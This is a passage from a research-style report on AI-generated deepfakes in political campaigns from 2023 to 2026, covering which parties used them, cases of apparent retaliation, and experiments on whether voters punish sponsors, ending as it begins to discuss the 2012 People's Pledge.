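*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* covers everyday material from the campaign websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates in federal, state and local general elections from 2023 to 2025. Automatic detectors flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1 percent of about 104,600 images as AI-generated.

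Each campaign received a score from 0 (no detectable AI content) to 1 (only AI content). Other things equal, incumbents scored about 20 percent lower than challengers. Republicans scored only 5 percent higher than Democrats, a difference of 0.003 on the scale.

Challengers used AI more than incumbents, but a lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason. Better-funded campaigns scored slightly higher for AI use than poorer ones, and the researchers concluded that something besides funding probably explains the gap. Incumbents may have written much of their websites before the tools existed.

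The totals are less reliable than the comparisons between the parties, as long as the detectors err equally often for both. In a test on 170 AI-made images and 170 others, the image detector missed about a third of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged about 18 of the others, or roughly one in ten. That false-alarm rate is higher than the 6.1 percent of candidates' images it flagged, so many of those could be false alarms. The answer key for this test came from an earlier study, which had made some errors of its own.

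AI scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for state legislatures. But few places hold such elections in odd years, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of race.

Candidates almost never disclosed this use. The researchers found an AI notice on one website and on none of the 505 X posts whose images the detector had flagged. Spending reports revealed little more. They listed 129 candidates who paid for AI tools, mostly for voter contact and logistics, and only four of them bought tools that make images or graphics.

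Three differences explain most of the contrast between the candidate study and the Wesleyan count. The candidate study ends in 2025, before most of the AI ads appeared. It leaves out super PACs and party committees, which often pay for the harshest attacks. It also measures all of a candidate's posts and pages, most of which have nothing to do with faking an opponent, whereas researchers and reporters notice striking AI ads.

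A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants found that 83 percent of political professionals used AI at work at least weekly in 2026, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that 64 percent of Republican consultants used it daily, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. The survey measured use, so it doesn't show whether the two groups also differ in their views on ethics.

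The party gap thus widens as the use of AI becomes more public. It is tiny in routine content, moderate in consultants' offices and almost seven to one in the ads. Democrats seem to have little objection to the software itself, and their reluctance is mostly about showing voters synthetic scenes.

### An early exchange in 2023

One of the clearest cases of retaliation came before most of this growth. In May 2023 Donald Trump shared a clip that used AI-cloned voices to parody Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign launch. In June a DeSantis campaign account posted a video that mixed real photographs of Trump with AI images of him embracing Anthony Fauci, the scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. When critics objected, DeSantis aides pointed to fakes Trump had already shared.

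The order of events and the stated excuse both fit retaliation in kind. But DeSantis's reply used unlabeled images of Fauci that looked like photographs, which went further than Trump's parody, since nobody could have mistaken that for a recording.

The exchange didn't immediately set a new standard, since the Wesleyan researchers found almost no paid AI ads in the 2024 cycle. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, helps explain why. It found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). This is some of the best evidence that a norm existed, because it concerns what campaigns expected and not just what they did. But campaigns may have feared criticism of any AI use, including uses that deceived nobody.

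### Republican primaries in 2026

In the Texas Senate primary, the timing of two AI videos suggests retaliation, but the second targeted someone other than the candidate who posted the first. The Texas Tribune reviewed five months of candidates' ads on Facebook and YouTube. In mid-January Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, posted an AI video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, then a candidate in the Democratic primary. The video, which looked like animation and ended with an AI notice, illustrated Paxton's claim that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". On 21 January Cornyn posted a more polished AI video with no notice. It mocked another Republican in the race, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" and didn't show Paxton.

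Cornyn had apparently been using AI for months by then, so he can't have started because of Paxton's video. His earlier images included a "Halloween Special" showing the Democrat Colin Allred as a green-skinned witch and one of James Talarico as a vampire called "Taxula".

Sonka (2026) reported that by early May Cornyn had also run an AI ad showing Paxton riding in a car with two alleged mistresses. The ad could have been a delayed reply to the dancing video, but the two men were by then in a runoff, where a candidate will attack his only opponent with whatever tools he already uses. Paxton won the runoff on 26 May.

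The 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district looks more like tit-for-tat. WKMS's *AI 'deepfake' ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) describes ads that faked each candidate. A super PAC supporting Representative Thomas Massie ran an AI ad against Ed Gallrein. About a month later, Gallrein's side ran the "throuple" ad, which showed Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. Massie called that ad "disgusting and defamatory", according to WUKY's *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'* (2026), although his own side had run a fake first.

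The record lacks evidence that the first ad caused the second. The group behind the "throuple" ad had spent $4.5 million attacking Massie since the previous summer, so it hardly needed a provocation. The race was also becoming harsher in ways that had little to do with AI. Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026) describes an ad that accused Gallrein of being "bought and paid for by the LGBTQ mafia".

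The Kentucky case does match the game theory in two other respects. Kentucky 4th PAC, which paid for the ad against Gallrein, registered only in mid-March, about nine weeks before the 19 May primary, which Massie lost. The PAC therefore had the short horizon of a group set up for a single race. Allies of each candidate also blamed the other candidate for ads that outside groups had made, the kind of mistake that can start a feud. Outside groups paid for 77 percent of the advertising in the last two weeks before the primary and just after it.

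In the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, AI spread from one candidate to another without a direct exchange. Brad Raffensperger ran several AI ads that showed his opponents firing guns in the air and fighting with padded poles. In the runoff, Burt Jones released an ad made entirely with AI that showed Rick Jackson shoveling money into a furnace. Axios reported on both candidates' ads but did not report an AI reply from Jackson.

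Jones may have learned from Raffensperger, but he used what he learned against someone else. A simpler explanation is that Jones was being outspent, which makes AI attractive to a candidate. Jackson spent more than $10 million on ads in the two weeks to 24 May, while Jones spent a little over $4 million. The scenes were also so absurd that they strained the norm much less than a realistic deepfake would.

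In all three primaries, both sides or several candidates used AI. Only in Kentucky did the timing fit retaliation, and the general spread of AI in campaigns would explain the Kentucky case almost as well.

### General elections: one side fakes, the other complains

Most of the prominent deepfakes in general elections showed Democrats. Solender surveyed six races in October.

| Race | Democrat in the AI ads | Reported reply |
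|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Senate | Jon Ossoff | Demanded that the ad come down |
| Kentucky, 6th district | Zach Dembo | Called it the start of a dangerous path for democracy |
| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | None reported |
| New York, governor | Kathy Hochul | State Democrats asked election officials to investigate |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Josh Shapiro | A spokesman called the ad cheap and dishonest |
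| Texas, Senate | James Talarico | Said the ads lied about him, and ran ads attacking them |

Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports the New York complaint. None of the six Democrats appears to have answered with a deepfake. Reporters probably didn't miss many such replies, since any of them would have been news.

Six races are enough to rule out a strong tendency to retaliate, but not a weak one. If each target of a deepfake had a 28 percent chance of replying in kind, in line with the House advertising data, all six would hold back about 14 percent of the time. If the chance were 90 percent, close to the Senate estimate, all six would hold back about one time in a million. These calculations assume the candidates decide independently, but six Democrats running in the same year share advisers and voters, so the evidence against strong retaliation is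 somewhat weaker than the second figure implies.

A campaign can release a deepfake without any provocation from the target, as happened in Georgia. In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate, released a deepfake of Ossoff supporting the government shutdown. Asked about farmers, the fake Ossoff says, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram", which Ossoff never said. Collins defended the ad by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

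Collins was copying an ally. The NRSC had posted its Schumer video a month earlier, and the White House had been posting AI images for some time. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero that the administration's habit was "a really normalizing force". Tit-for-tat concerns only what rivals do to each other, but a norm can also fail because campaigns see someone on their own side break it without consequences.

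### Talarico's replies

Talarico had the most opportunities to retaliate. On 11 March 2026 the NRSC posted an AI-generated video of him reading his old posts on X. In June Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published six AI ads over several days, including one that showed him wearing a dress and singing about transgender children. Paxton's campaign followed with the ad that showed Talarico drawing on a Bible.

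Several of these ads used real remarks, but less faithfully than the NRSC had. Talarico once said that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". One of the June ads shows him rolling out a welcome mat for armed men and leaves out the lock. The song implies that he supports changing children's gender, although he says he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

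In late October, Talarico was still answering the attacks with ordinary footage. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes an ad in which he walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks. He denies their claims one by one and says the truth about Paxton is "bad enough" without AI. Another ad accuses Paxton of selling off Texas for data centers and carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

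Besides advertising a virtue, the notice raises the penalty for changing course, because a candidate who has shown it on television would look foolish if he then used a deepfake of his opponent. Talarico had another reason to be consistent, because as a state legislator he had tried to ban deepfakes in campaigns.

He would also have had trouble deciding whom to punish. More than $112 million went into ads in the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of it, and Paxton's own campaign spent almost nothing. A deepfake of Paxton would have punished a candidate who benefited from the ads but hadn't paid for most of them.

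### Newsom's parodies

Gavin Newsom's AI parodies of Trump are more directly a response to a rival's conduct than the ads in Kentucky or Texas, because the joke depends on Trump having used AI this way first. Weigel notes that Newsom's accounts use more AI imagery than any other Democratic campaign. Newsom also led his party's retaliation over redistricting, so he may be unusually willing to copy an opponent's tactics.

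But Newsom has copied Trump's style of self-promotion and mockery, not the practice of inventing realistic footage of an opponent. His posts are also parody, so he would have much less reason to continue if Trump gave up AI memes, whereas conduct in a low-norm equilibrium would continue after the quarrel that started it ended.

Crockett's video from December 2025 is of the same type. It shows her as a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. It came from an established parody channel, and YouTube labelled it as synthetic. An ad for Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for the House in Maryland, used anonymous AI-generated men instead of real people. The men wore suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobbying group) and threw golden basketballs at a carnival.

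### What Republicans say

Republican operatives most often cite cost as their reason for using AI. Joanna Rodriguez of the NRSC has cited it, and other Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. The strategist Eric Wilson told Weigel that Republicans also have a professional edge over Democrats: "we're willing to push the envelope on this stuff and take risks".

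A second defence is that the ads only visualize what the target really said or did. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, used AI versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to mock her opponent's voting record. Her spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the campaign discloses its use of AI and makes only points that it can document. That rule is stricter than the one most campaigns follow. If other campaigns adopted it, the new norm would allow ads to invent scenes but not accusations. Collins's ad would break that norm because it shows Ossoff making a damaging admission that he never made.

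Republicans also defend some ads as labelled satire. The NRSC showed Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, outside a women's bathroom, with a notice that read "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands". The notice both disclosed the use of AI and insulted Cooper. In New York, an ad for Bruce Blakeman said his campaign had asked AI for a "truthful" Hochul ad, then showed a man offering her crack outside a police precinct.

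None of these defences cites a Democratic fake as the reason. If Republicans thought they were retaliating, they would probably have said that the other side did it first, as DeSantis's aides did in 2023. Campaigns don't always give their real reasons, but they seldom leave out an excuse that would help them.

Travis Ridout, another director of the Wesleyan project, explains the party gap differently. He told Rogelberg that campaigns are usually slow to adopt new technology because they worry about ethics and how their own supporters will react. Republican voters are more likely to be neutral or favourable towards AI ads, partly because Trump supports the industry. In the terms of the earlier example, Republican campaigns face a smaller penalty. Some Republican operatives, however, warned that deepfakes could make voters think the people behind them are dishonest.

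### What Democrats say

Democrats talk mostly about trust. The National Democratic Training Committee's course on AI, which more than 1,000 people have taken, advises candidates not to make fake videos of opponents because they undermine "democratic discourse and voter trust". The committee's founder, Kelly Dietrich, told Shuham that Democrats want to win honestly, while Republicans "just want to win". Party loyalty may bias his comparison, but the course is a real attempt to teach a norm, and it began before most of the 2026 ads appeared.

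Valentina Perez of the Democratic ad firm GMMB said her firm asks clients to consider whether visible AI would undercut their message. Many Democrats worry about looking hypocritical, about privacy, and about the livelihoods of artists and camera crews. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding and data analysis.

Democrats have used AI behind the scenes. About 200 campaigns use CampSight, a tool from the advocacy arm of the progressive group Run for Something. It tracks the answers voters get from chatbots about candidates. A Democratic fundraising firm drafts emails with AI as soon as news breaks. It also tested appeals on AI-generated donors, but stopped when the responses relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color".

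Some Democrats want to go further. Julian Mulvey, whose firm makes ads for Zohran Mamdani and Graham Platner, told Weigel that AI offers "too many visual storytelling opportunities to not embrace", but he also praised California's rules against putting words in opponents' mouths. He argues for using AI because it is useful, not as retaliation, and his approach would leave the norm against deepfakes in place.

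It is hard to tell how many Democrats avoid deepfakes on principle and how many would use them if they stopped fearing a backlash. Democrats give both reasons, but their public statements probably overstate the role of principle. They also have an interest in making their restraint look noble while it helps them attack Republicans as dishonest.

### Elections in other countries

Both sides used AI-generated media in Argentina's presidential runoff in November 2023. Sergio Massa's campaign circulated a video, labeled as AI-generated, in which Javier Milei explains how a market in human organs would work. Milei shared an AI image of Massa as a uniformed communist leader. Both camps and their supporters produced such images throughout the race, so it is hard to say that either was responding to the other.

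A more deceptive fake appeared in Argentina in May 2025. On the eve of a Buenos Aires city election, accounts friendly to Milei spread a deepfake of former president Mauricio Macri appearing to announce that his party's leading candidate had withdrawn and to endorse Milei's candidate. This fits the idea that standards kept falling after 2023. But Macri had backed Milei in the 2023 runoff, so the deepfake wasn't a reply to an attack in that race.

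In India, rival parties posted AI videos within days of each other in September 2025. The Congress party in Bihar showed a figure resembling Prime Minister Narendra Modi being scolded in a dream by his late mother. Modi's party in Assam posted a video imagining the state under Muslim domination if the party lost power. The videos concerned different states and subjects, so they are better explained by both parties taking up AI than by one retaliating against the other.

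A Dutch case ended differently. Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, reporters revealed that two legislators from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page with hostile AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologized, and Timmermans's alliance went to the police instead of making images of its own. Penalties from an offender's own side, such as this apology, protected norms in several of the historical cases. American campaigns have seldom faced such penalties over AI.

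### Which links the record supports

The claim that tit-for-tat use of AI erodes campaign norms holds only if one side breaks a norm first, the other retaliates in kind, the conduct lasts, and elections are harmed. The first breach is well established. Collins's ad used realistic video to show his opponent, Ossoff, saying things he never said, which few people on either side had thought acceptable a year earlier.

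There is little evidence of retaliation in kind. DeSantis's images of Trump and Newsom's parodies are the best American examples, and the Kentucky primary is a possible third. But six general-election races had no known reply in kind, and the Democratic share of AI ads fell while Republican attacks multiplied. The general elections of 2026 are better described as one party adopting AI while the other abstained than as tit-for-tat.

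It is still uncertain whether the conduct will last, since convincing video has been cheap to make for only one full election cycle. But Republicans were already opening races with deepfakes against opponents who hadn't made any, so their restraint had weakened without retaliation. The most informative change in 2028 would be among Democrats. If new Democratic candidates start with deepfakes and say that everyone now does it, expectations will have shifted as the erosion claim predicts, even though few Democrats retaliated at the time.

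Harm doesn't follow from the number of ads or the money behind them, and depends instead on how voters respond.

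## Experiments and polls: do voters punish campaigns that fake their opponents?

Almost all American voters say it is wrong for a campaign to fake an opponent's words, but experiments have found little sign that they turn against the party responsible. Some studies find a penalty, mainly when people watch a clearly labeled AI ad from a candidate they have never heard of. No published experiment seems to have tested whether voters forgive a deepfake more readily when the other side posted one first.

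### What voters say

Shortly before the midterms, the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit associated with the political consultants' trade association, polled 1,568 likely voters. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports their views on three uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Unacceptable without a notice | Unacceptable with a notice |
|---|---|---|
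| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

According to Shuham, about nine in ten respondents called the fake video "completely unacceptable", the strongest answer available, whether or not it carried a notice. Republicans had been running such ads for a year by then, so the public's sense of what campaigns ought to do had evidently survived. Nobody seems to have asked the same question earlier, so it could still have weakened a little.

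Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured barring campaigns from using deepfakes, in surveys covering 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts.

In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 45 percent of 1,000 people surveyed in May said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they learned that the campaign had used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts. Few voters will learn this, because candidates almost never disclose routine use. The figure also includes people who would never have voted for the candidate anyway.

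### What happens when voters learn about a deception

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran three studies between April and June 2024 to test whether voters who disapprove of a campaign's use of AI also penalize the campaign. In the first, a survey of 1,199 Americans, 68 percent rated a deepfake attacking an opponent above the midpoint of a seven-point scale of norm violation. But 48 percent did the same for using AI to decide where a campaign should put its resources. Polls on deepfakes therefore probably partly measure a dislike of AI in general.

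The second study randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about campaigns using AI for deception, for internal operations or for voter outreach, or to read nothing. People who read about deception were more worried than the others and more likely to see a norm violation, but their opinions of the parties and their views on whether elections are fair did not change. This is weak evidence against the idea that deepfakes damage trust in elections, although reading one short text is much weaker exposure than months of ads.

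The third study tested whether partisans penalize parties for deceptive AI use. It included 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Within each group, some people read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some read about it by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Partisans who read about their own party's deception were more likely to see a norm violation than those who read nothing, but they rated their party no lower. Reading about deception also did not lower independents' ratings of either party or partisans' ratings of the opposing party.

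The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a given size, and found no substantial shift in any group. Each comparison had roughly 500 people per side, which by a standard calculation is usually enough to detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. The study could have missed a smaller penalty that could still decide a close race.

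A more serious limitation is that the study measured opinions of parties. A Texan could think less of Ken Paxton after his Bible ad without thinking less of the Republican Party, because one candidate's deepfake is a tiny part of what anyone knows about the party. Partisans may also already rate the other party so low that their opinion has little room to fall. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the study's short written descriptions may understate the effect of emotional videos that people see repeatedly and discuss with friends.

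Participants in these experiments penalized the AI industry for the deception rather than the campaigns. In the second study, 38 percent of those who read about deceptive uses wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. In the third, Democrats became more supportive of a halt regardless of which party was responsible for the deception. A campaign that posts a deepfake may therefore keep the benefit while technology companies take much of the blame.

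Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found a penalty for a different use of AI: contacting voters. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Either a human or an AI chatbot made the contact, with the aim of either informing or persuading. In both countries, people thought AI outreach was less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds than human outreach. It also made them more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns and less trusting of the organization behind the outreach. An open attempt to persuade had similar effects, even when a human made it.

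So voters do sometimes think less of whoever uses AI. The results may differ because people have firm, long-held opinions of the Democratic and Republican parties, but form their opinion of an organization in an experiment on the spot. Neither experiment measured votes.

### Why disapproval need not cost votes

People can judge a tactic by itself in a poll, but in an election they have to choose between candidates. A Republican voter who dislikes deepfakes can punish a Republican candidate who uses them only by helping a Democrat win, or by staying home.

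In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured how voters weigh democratic principles against party and policy. They showed Americans pairs of hypothetical candidates who differed in party and policy, and gave some candidates a position that violated democratic principles, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. On average, candidates with such a position lost about 12 percent of the vote. In pairings that resembled real elections, with the parties far apart on policy, the loss fell to about 3.5 percent. Graham and Svolik considered this a weak check on politicians. It would still be enough to swing a close Senate race, but ignoring a court is much more serious than faking a video, so the penalty for a deepfake is probably smaller.

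Nearly all voters can disapprove of a deepfake and still barely punish the candidate who used it. Suppose a candidate has half the vote and 95 percent of voters object to the candidate's deepfake. If one in fifty of the candidate's own supporters switches sides, the candidate loses by two points. If they stay home instead, the candidate loses by about one point. If the deepfake also wins over one in fifty of the target's supporters, that gain cancels even the two-point loss.

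Low expectations may also protect a campaign that fakes its opponent, because a voter who already assumes that campaigns lie learns little about a candidate from one more fabrication. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 53 percent of adults said that Republican campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts, and 47 percent said so of Democratic ones.

Voters also can't punish a fake that they don't recognize. In a Scripps News poll, about four in ten voters said an AI ad had fooled them (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). The true share could be higher, because voters who never found out they were fooled would have answered no.

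Julie Sweet of the consultants' association told Greenwood that a campaign's goal is still "to get to 50 percent plus one", so what matters is whether the technology helps. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59 percent of campaign professionals were at least somewhat concerned about a backlash from voters. This fear can restrain campaigns even if voters wouldn't punish them, but only until enough campaigns try deepfakes and see no backlash.

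### Labels and the sponsor

The strongest evidence that voters punish the sponsor comes from experiments with disclosure labels. In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with a notice that the ad used AI. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, viewers who saw the notice found the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing. When an attack ad carried the notice, they tended to think worse of its sponsor than of its target.

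Scott Brennen, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the effects were largest for ads from the viewer's own party. People had already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label could hardly reduce the ratings further. Brennen noted that ads rarely change which candidate people choose but can affect turnout and donations, and campaigns aim those ads at their own supporters. A label that puts off supporters could therefore matter more than it appears to.

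This seems to contradict the finding that partisans don't mark down their own party. But the New York participants were rating a fictional candidate they had just been introduced to, so their only loyalty was to the party. The experiment probably overstates the penalty a famous senator would face, though it may be about right for an unknown candidate for a state legislature.

A second experiment suggests that viewers react more to the label than to the AI. The AAPC Foundation produced two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral race from the same script, one of which used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*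 reports that approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI.

Consultants have a commercial interest in showing that labels do harm, but the New York results also suggest this. If both are right, labels are a poor way to enforce a norm against deepfakes, because a campaign is penalised for admitting that it retouched a background but not for posting an unlabelled deepfake, unless somebody notices.

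A campaign can also avoid much of the penalty by making the label small. In the mayoral experiment, trust fell measurably when the label was in larger type, but many viewers missed it in smaller type. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told KEYT that he missed the label on the Senate Republicans' deepfake of James Talarico when he first watched it.

Labels also do little to weaken a message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but Gallegos and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how persuasive the messages were. Older people, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

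The result may not apply to deepfakes. An argument for a policy can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a video of a politician boasting about a bribe is persuasive mainly because it looks like evidence. Labeling content as AI-generated should therefore reduce the persuasiveness of a deepfake more than that of an essay.

### Damage to the target

Yet people can think less of a politician because of a video they believe is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi in the United States and Sybrand Buma in the Netherlands. Participants in both countries found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos, probably because the politicians said such odd things. Their opinions of the politicians dropped anyway, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. This supports the philosopher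 Cailin O'Connor's warning to Walker that recognizing a fake may not protect its target.

More believable fakes may work as well as real footage. In a Utah Valley University study, described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, researchers found no statistically significant difference in how much real and synthetic videos changed people's opinions, though the study could have missed a difference that exists. Participants rated the deepfakes at least as credible as the genuine videos, and those most confident in their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong.

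A campaign has to weigh the harm a deepfake does to its target against the harm to itself. The Dutch deepfake of Buma and the American one of Pelosi did not come from a rival candidate, so viewers had no sponsor to blame. In the New York experiment, which did have a sponsor, the sponsor was harmed more than the target. A deepfake is therefore most likely to help a candidate when viewers don't connect the candidate to it, as can happen when an outside group buys the ad.

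### Does "they did it first" work as an excuse?

The erosion claim holds only if voters, or at least a campaign's own supporters, tolerate a second breach more than a first. Jungherr and colleagues did not test this in any of their studies, because they never told respondents that the other party had deceived voters first. The nearest evidence concerns more serious breaches.

Braley and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,973 American partisans for *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. The more willing people thought the other party's supporters were to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. That correlation might only mean that people who would subvert norms assume others would too. So they also ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, in which they truthfully told some partisans that their opponents were more committed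 to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. Those partisans became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

These experiments are good evidence that expectations about the other side affect how much voters tolerate. They also suggest that a politician could weaken a norm without breaking it, by persuading supporters that the other side is about to break it. But the study dealt with what opponents might do. Republican campaigns have already aired deepfakes of their opponents, so telling Democrats otherwise would not reassure them.

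Telling Democrats what Republican *voters* think might work better. In the AAPC Foundation's poll, 95 percent of likely voters called an undisclosed deepfake of an opponent unacceptable. If Republicans made up 45 percent of the sample, 89 percent of them would have objected even if the other 5 percent of voters were all Republicans. A Democrat who assumes that Republicans approve of their party's ads is probably wrong.

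Banda and Windett's study of ordinary attack ads also suggests that voters are lenient towards an attacked candidate who only matches the opponent's negativity. But a candidate who answers a deepfake with a deepfake can no longer campaign as the honest one, and Talarico clearly valued being able to do that.

An experiment could settle much of this by showing everyone the same deepfake attack ad. Researchers would tell one group nothing about what came before, a second group that the target had posted a deepfake of the sponsor a week earlier, and a third that the target had run an ordinary attack ad. If the second group rated the sponsor higher than the first did, voters would be treating provocation as an excuse. If the third group's ratings were just as high as the second's, voters would be excusing a deepfake as a response to any attack, whether or not that attack was a deepfake. The responses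 of the sponsor's own supporters would matter most, because few of the rival's supporters would have voted for the sponsor anyway.

### Dismissing true footage as fake

Deepfakes may also help politicians escape blame for things they really did. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend, and it is the one that worried Nate Persily.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician made this false claim. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others rallied supporters against the politician's enemies. Both kinds of response raised support for the politician, including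 among people from other parties, and both worked better than apologizing or staying silent.

The trick worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. That is reassuring, but it may no longer hold, because the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could make convincing fake video cheaply. If voters trusted video because it was hard to fake, each realistic deepfake gives them a reason to trust it less. Even labelled deepfakes could have this effect, since they show viewers what the software can do.

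Unlike the other harms, this one barely affects the campaign that posts the deepfake, and it can help any politician with an embarrassing recording, including that campaign's opponent. Ads that put the target's real words into an artificial scene make the problem worse, because the target can truthfully call the video fake and never address the words.

### Reading the 2026 results

Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of 2026, and he won. His win does not by itself show that voters punished Paxton for the ads, or that the ads failed. Republican strategists apparently did not draw either conclusion, since they said after the election that they would keep experimenting with AI. Before the vote, strategists and experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) had said that the ads appeared to be effective.

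Other races suggest the opposite. Representative Thomas Massie lost his Kentucky primary by 10 points after the "throuple" ad. He had warned that its makers hoped older voters would believe it, and researchers on ageing and deception told The Washington Times (2026) that his worry was reasonable. His opponent, Ed Gallrein, did especially well among older voters, but he also had Donald Trump's endorsement and millions of dollars of outside support. A Washington Times reporter called the link between the ad and the result "quite debatable". Massie's allies had also deepfaked Gallrein, so whoever lost would have been both a victim and a beneficiary of deepfakes.

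Losing candidates' explanations are not reliable evidence either. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* mentions a Louisiana mayoral candidate who cited a deepfake ad as one reason for his defeat. He may have been right, but a losing candidate would find that easier to accept than most other explanations.

Some failed AI campaigns are not evidence of how voters treat a candidate who fakes an opponent. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, asks whether the money was well spent and mentions Steve Hilton, who appeared as a gladiator in an AI ad and lost the race for governor of California. That ad glorified Hilton himself, in a scene that nobody could take for real.

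The national swing toward Democrats makes the results especially hard to interpret. Republicans ran most of the AI ads in a year when Democrats won the House comfortably. If every AI ad had gained its sponsor one point while the national swing took four from Republicans, Republican sponsors would still have ended up three points worse off, and the ads would have looked like a mistake.

Campaigns also choose whom to fake. They spend most on opponents who might beat them, so a list of heavily deepfaked candidates will include many winners even if deepfakes hurt. Talarico also benefited from Republicans' earlier attacks on Paxton over alleged affairs. He paid for ads that turned the fakes against their makers, so the result reflects both the fakes and his response. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* adds that his social media team had already given voters plenty of real footage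 to compare with the fakes. A candidate whom voters knew less well might have suffered more.

Even a study of many races would probably miss a small effect, because too few races have deepfakes. Suppose a deepfake changes the sponsor's vote share by one point, and results typically differ from a good forecast by five points for unrelated reasons. Researchers would need about 400 races with deepfakes and 400 without to have a good chance of detecting the effect. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found only 220 AI ads of any kind, several of them in the same races.

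A better method would be to compare similar voters who saw different ads by chance. Television markets cross county and state lines, so neighbours on opposite sides of a market boundary can live in the same district but see different commercials. A party committee could go further and randomly assign some markets a deepfake and others an ordinary attack ad with the same message. That would show the effect of the deepfake itself, but the committee would have little reason to publish the result.

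## Pledges between campaigns: what has been tried and what made them hold

Rival candidates can promise each other not to use a tactic, and occasionally they keep the promise. The best-documented case concerns money rather than AI. In January 2012 Scott Brown, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed the People's Pledge to keep outside groups' ads out of their race. It held until election day in what was then the most expensive Senate race in American history. Few candidates have managed to repeat it, and the pledges that parties and consultants have since made about AI lack most of the features that made it work.

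### How the People's Pledge worked

Outside groups had already spent millions of dollars on the race. Crossroads GPS, a conservative group linked to the strategist Karl Rove, had spent $1.12 million attacking Warren, and the League of Conservation Voters had attacked Brown. The candidates could not forbid such ads, so they agreed to penalize themselves when such ads ran.

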